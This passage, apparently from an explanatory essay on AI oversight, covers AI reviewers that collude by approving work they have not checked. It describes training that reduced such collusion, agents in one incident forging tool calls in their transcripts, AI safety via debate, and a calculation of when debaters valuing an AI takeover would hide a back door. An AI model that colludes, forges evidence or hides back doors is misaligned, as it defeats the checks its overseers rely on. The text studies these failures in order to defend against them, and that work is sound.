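When 87 per cent of the work is correct, the extra penalty has to be above about 11 to deter a reviewer from accepting work without checking it. When 99 per cent is correct, it has to be above 196. The better the work usually is, the more the reviewer gains by not checking it. This is a particular problem when trying to catch a power-seeking system, which would probably do nearly all of its work properly.

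Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with rewards that depended on the evidence the reviewer had. A reviewer with the complete log gained 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it lost 1 for accepting the work and got 0 for rejecting it, whether or not the work was good. A simple program checked whether the log had arrived. The researchers also rewarded the agents for doing their own tasks correctly, because training them only to review had made their other work worse.

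On ten sequences not used in training, collusion fell from 65 to 1 per cent of rounds, while the agents' success at their own tasks hardly changed (87.0 per cent before and 86.5 per cent after). The trained agents were still told that their rejections were wrong, but rarely changed their behaviour in response. They also rejected 70 per cent of faulty work, up from 25 per cent, counting rounds in which the log could fit and rounds in which it couldn't. When a trained agent worked with an untrained one, it accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of verdicts, so a developer might not have to retrain every system.

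The method requires evidence that a program can verify. A program can confirm that a log arrived or that a test passed, but not that a strategic plan is wise. The agents must also be unable to alter the evidence. Luo and colleagues note that agents in the Hugging Face incident forged tool calls in their own transcripts, and they suggest signed records or logs that nobody can edit. AI control researchers look for protocols that stay safe even when the models try to subvert them.

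The training corrected a habit that agents had learned from bad feedback. But a checker with its own long-term goal could learn to follow the rule in training and still approve a back door later, particularly if the complete log had arrived and only the checker understood it.

### Setting checkers against each other

Another remedy is to give the systems opposed incentives, so that each gains by exposing the other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a well-known version in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person picks as the winner the one that gave the more useful and truthful information. The proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to expose. For example, if one system claims that a network design is secure, the other can win by pointing to the line of code that contains a back door.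 The judge then has to understand only that line, not the whole design.

In a small early test, two programs debated which digit an image showed. They revealed pixels to a judge, a third program, which saw only six pixels. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59 to 89 per cent. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between language models helped judges answer questions about stories they hadn't read. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time without a debate and 88 per cent with one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 48 and 76 per cent.

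Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found more limited benefits from debate. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

These experiments mostly assigned the debaters opposite answers and measured whether judges found the truth, so they provide little evidence about whether debaters would keep quiet to help each other. Shi and colleagues' study isn't evidence against debate either, because its agents shared their points and neither could gain by exposing the other. Milder incentives have had some success. In earlier research that Cahyono describes, making agents forfeit a deposit if they were caught colluding reduced collusion, but his own penalties often failed once agents had formed the habit.

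In a debate, AI systems compete only for the judge's verdict. Suppose two debaters both know about a back door. If one exposes it, that debater wins and scores 1. If neither mentions it, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected score of 0.5. A debater whose only goal is a high score should therefore expose the back door.

But suppose that a debater would also benefit if the back door survived and let some AI system take power. If it values that outcome at B and the chance of it is q, keeping quiet is worth 0.5 + qB, so it prefers to keep quiet whenever qB is more than 0.5. A debater that valued the takeover at 1,000 times a win would keep quiet if it thought the chance of success was more than 1 in 2,000, provided that it expected its opponent to keep quiet too. This fits davidad's view that two very capable debaters would probably collude. A developer can ensure that any points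 one debater gains are lost by the other, but it also has to make sure that the debaters don't both want something else more than points.
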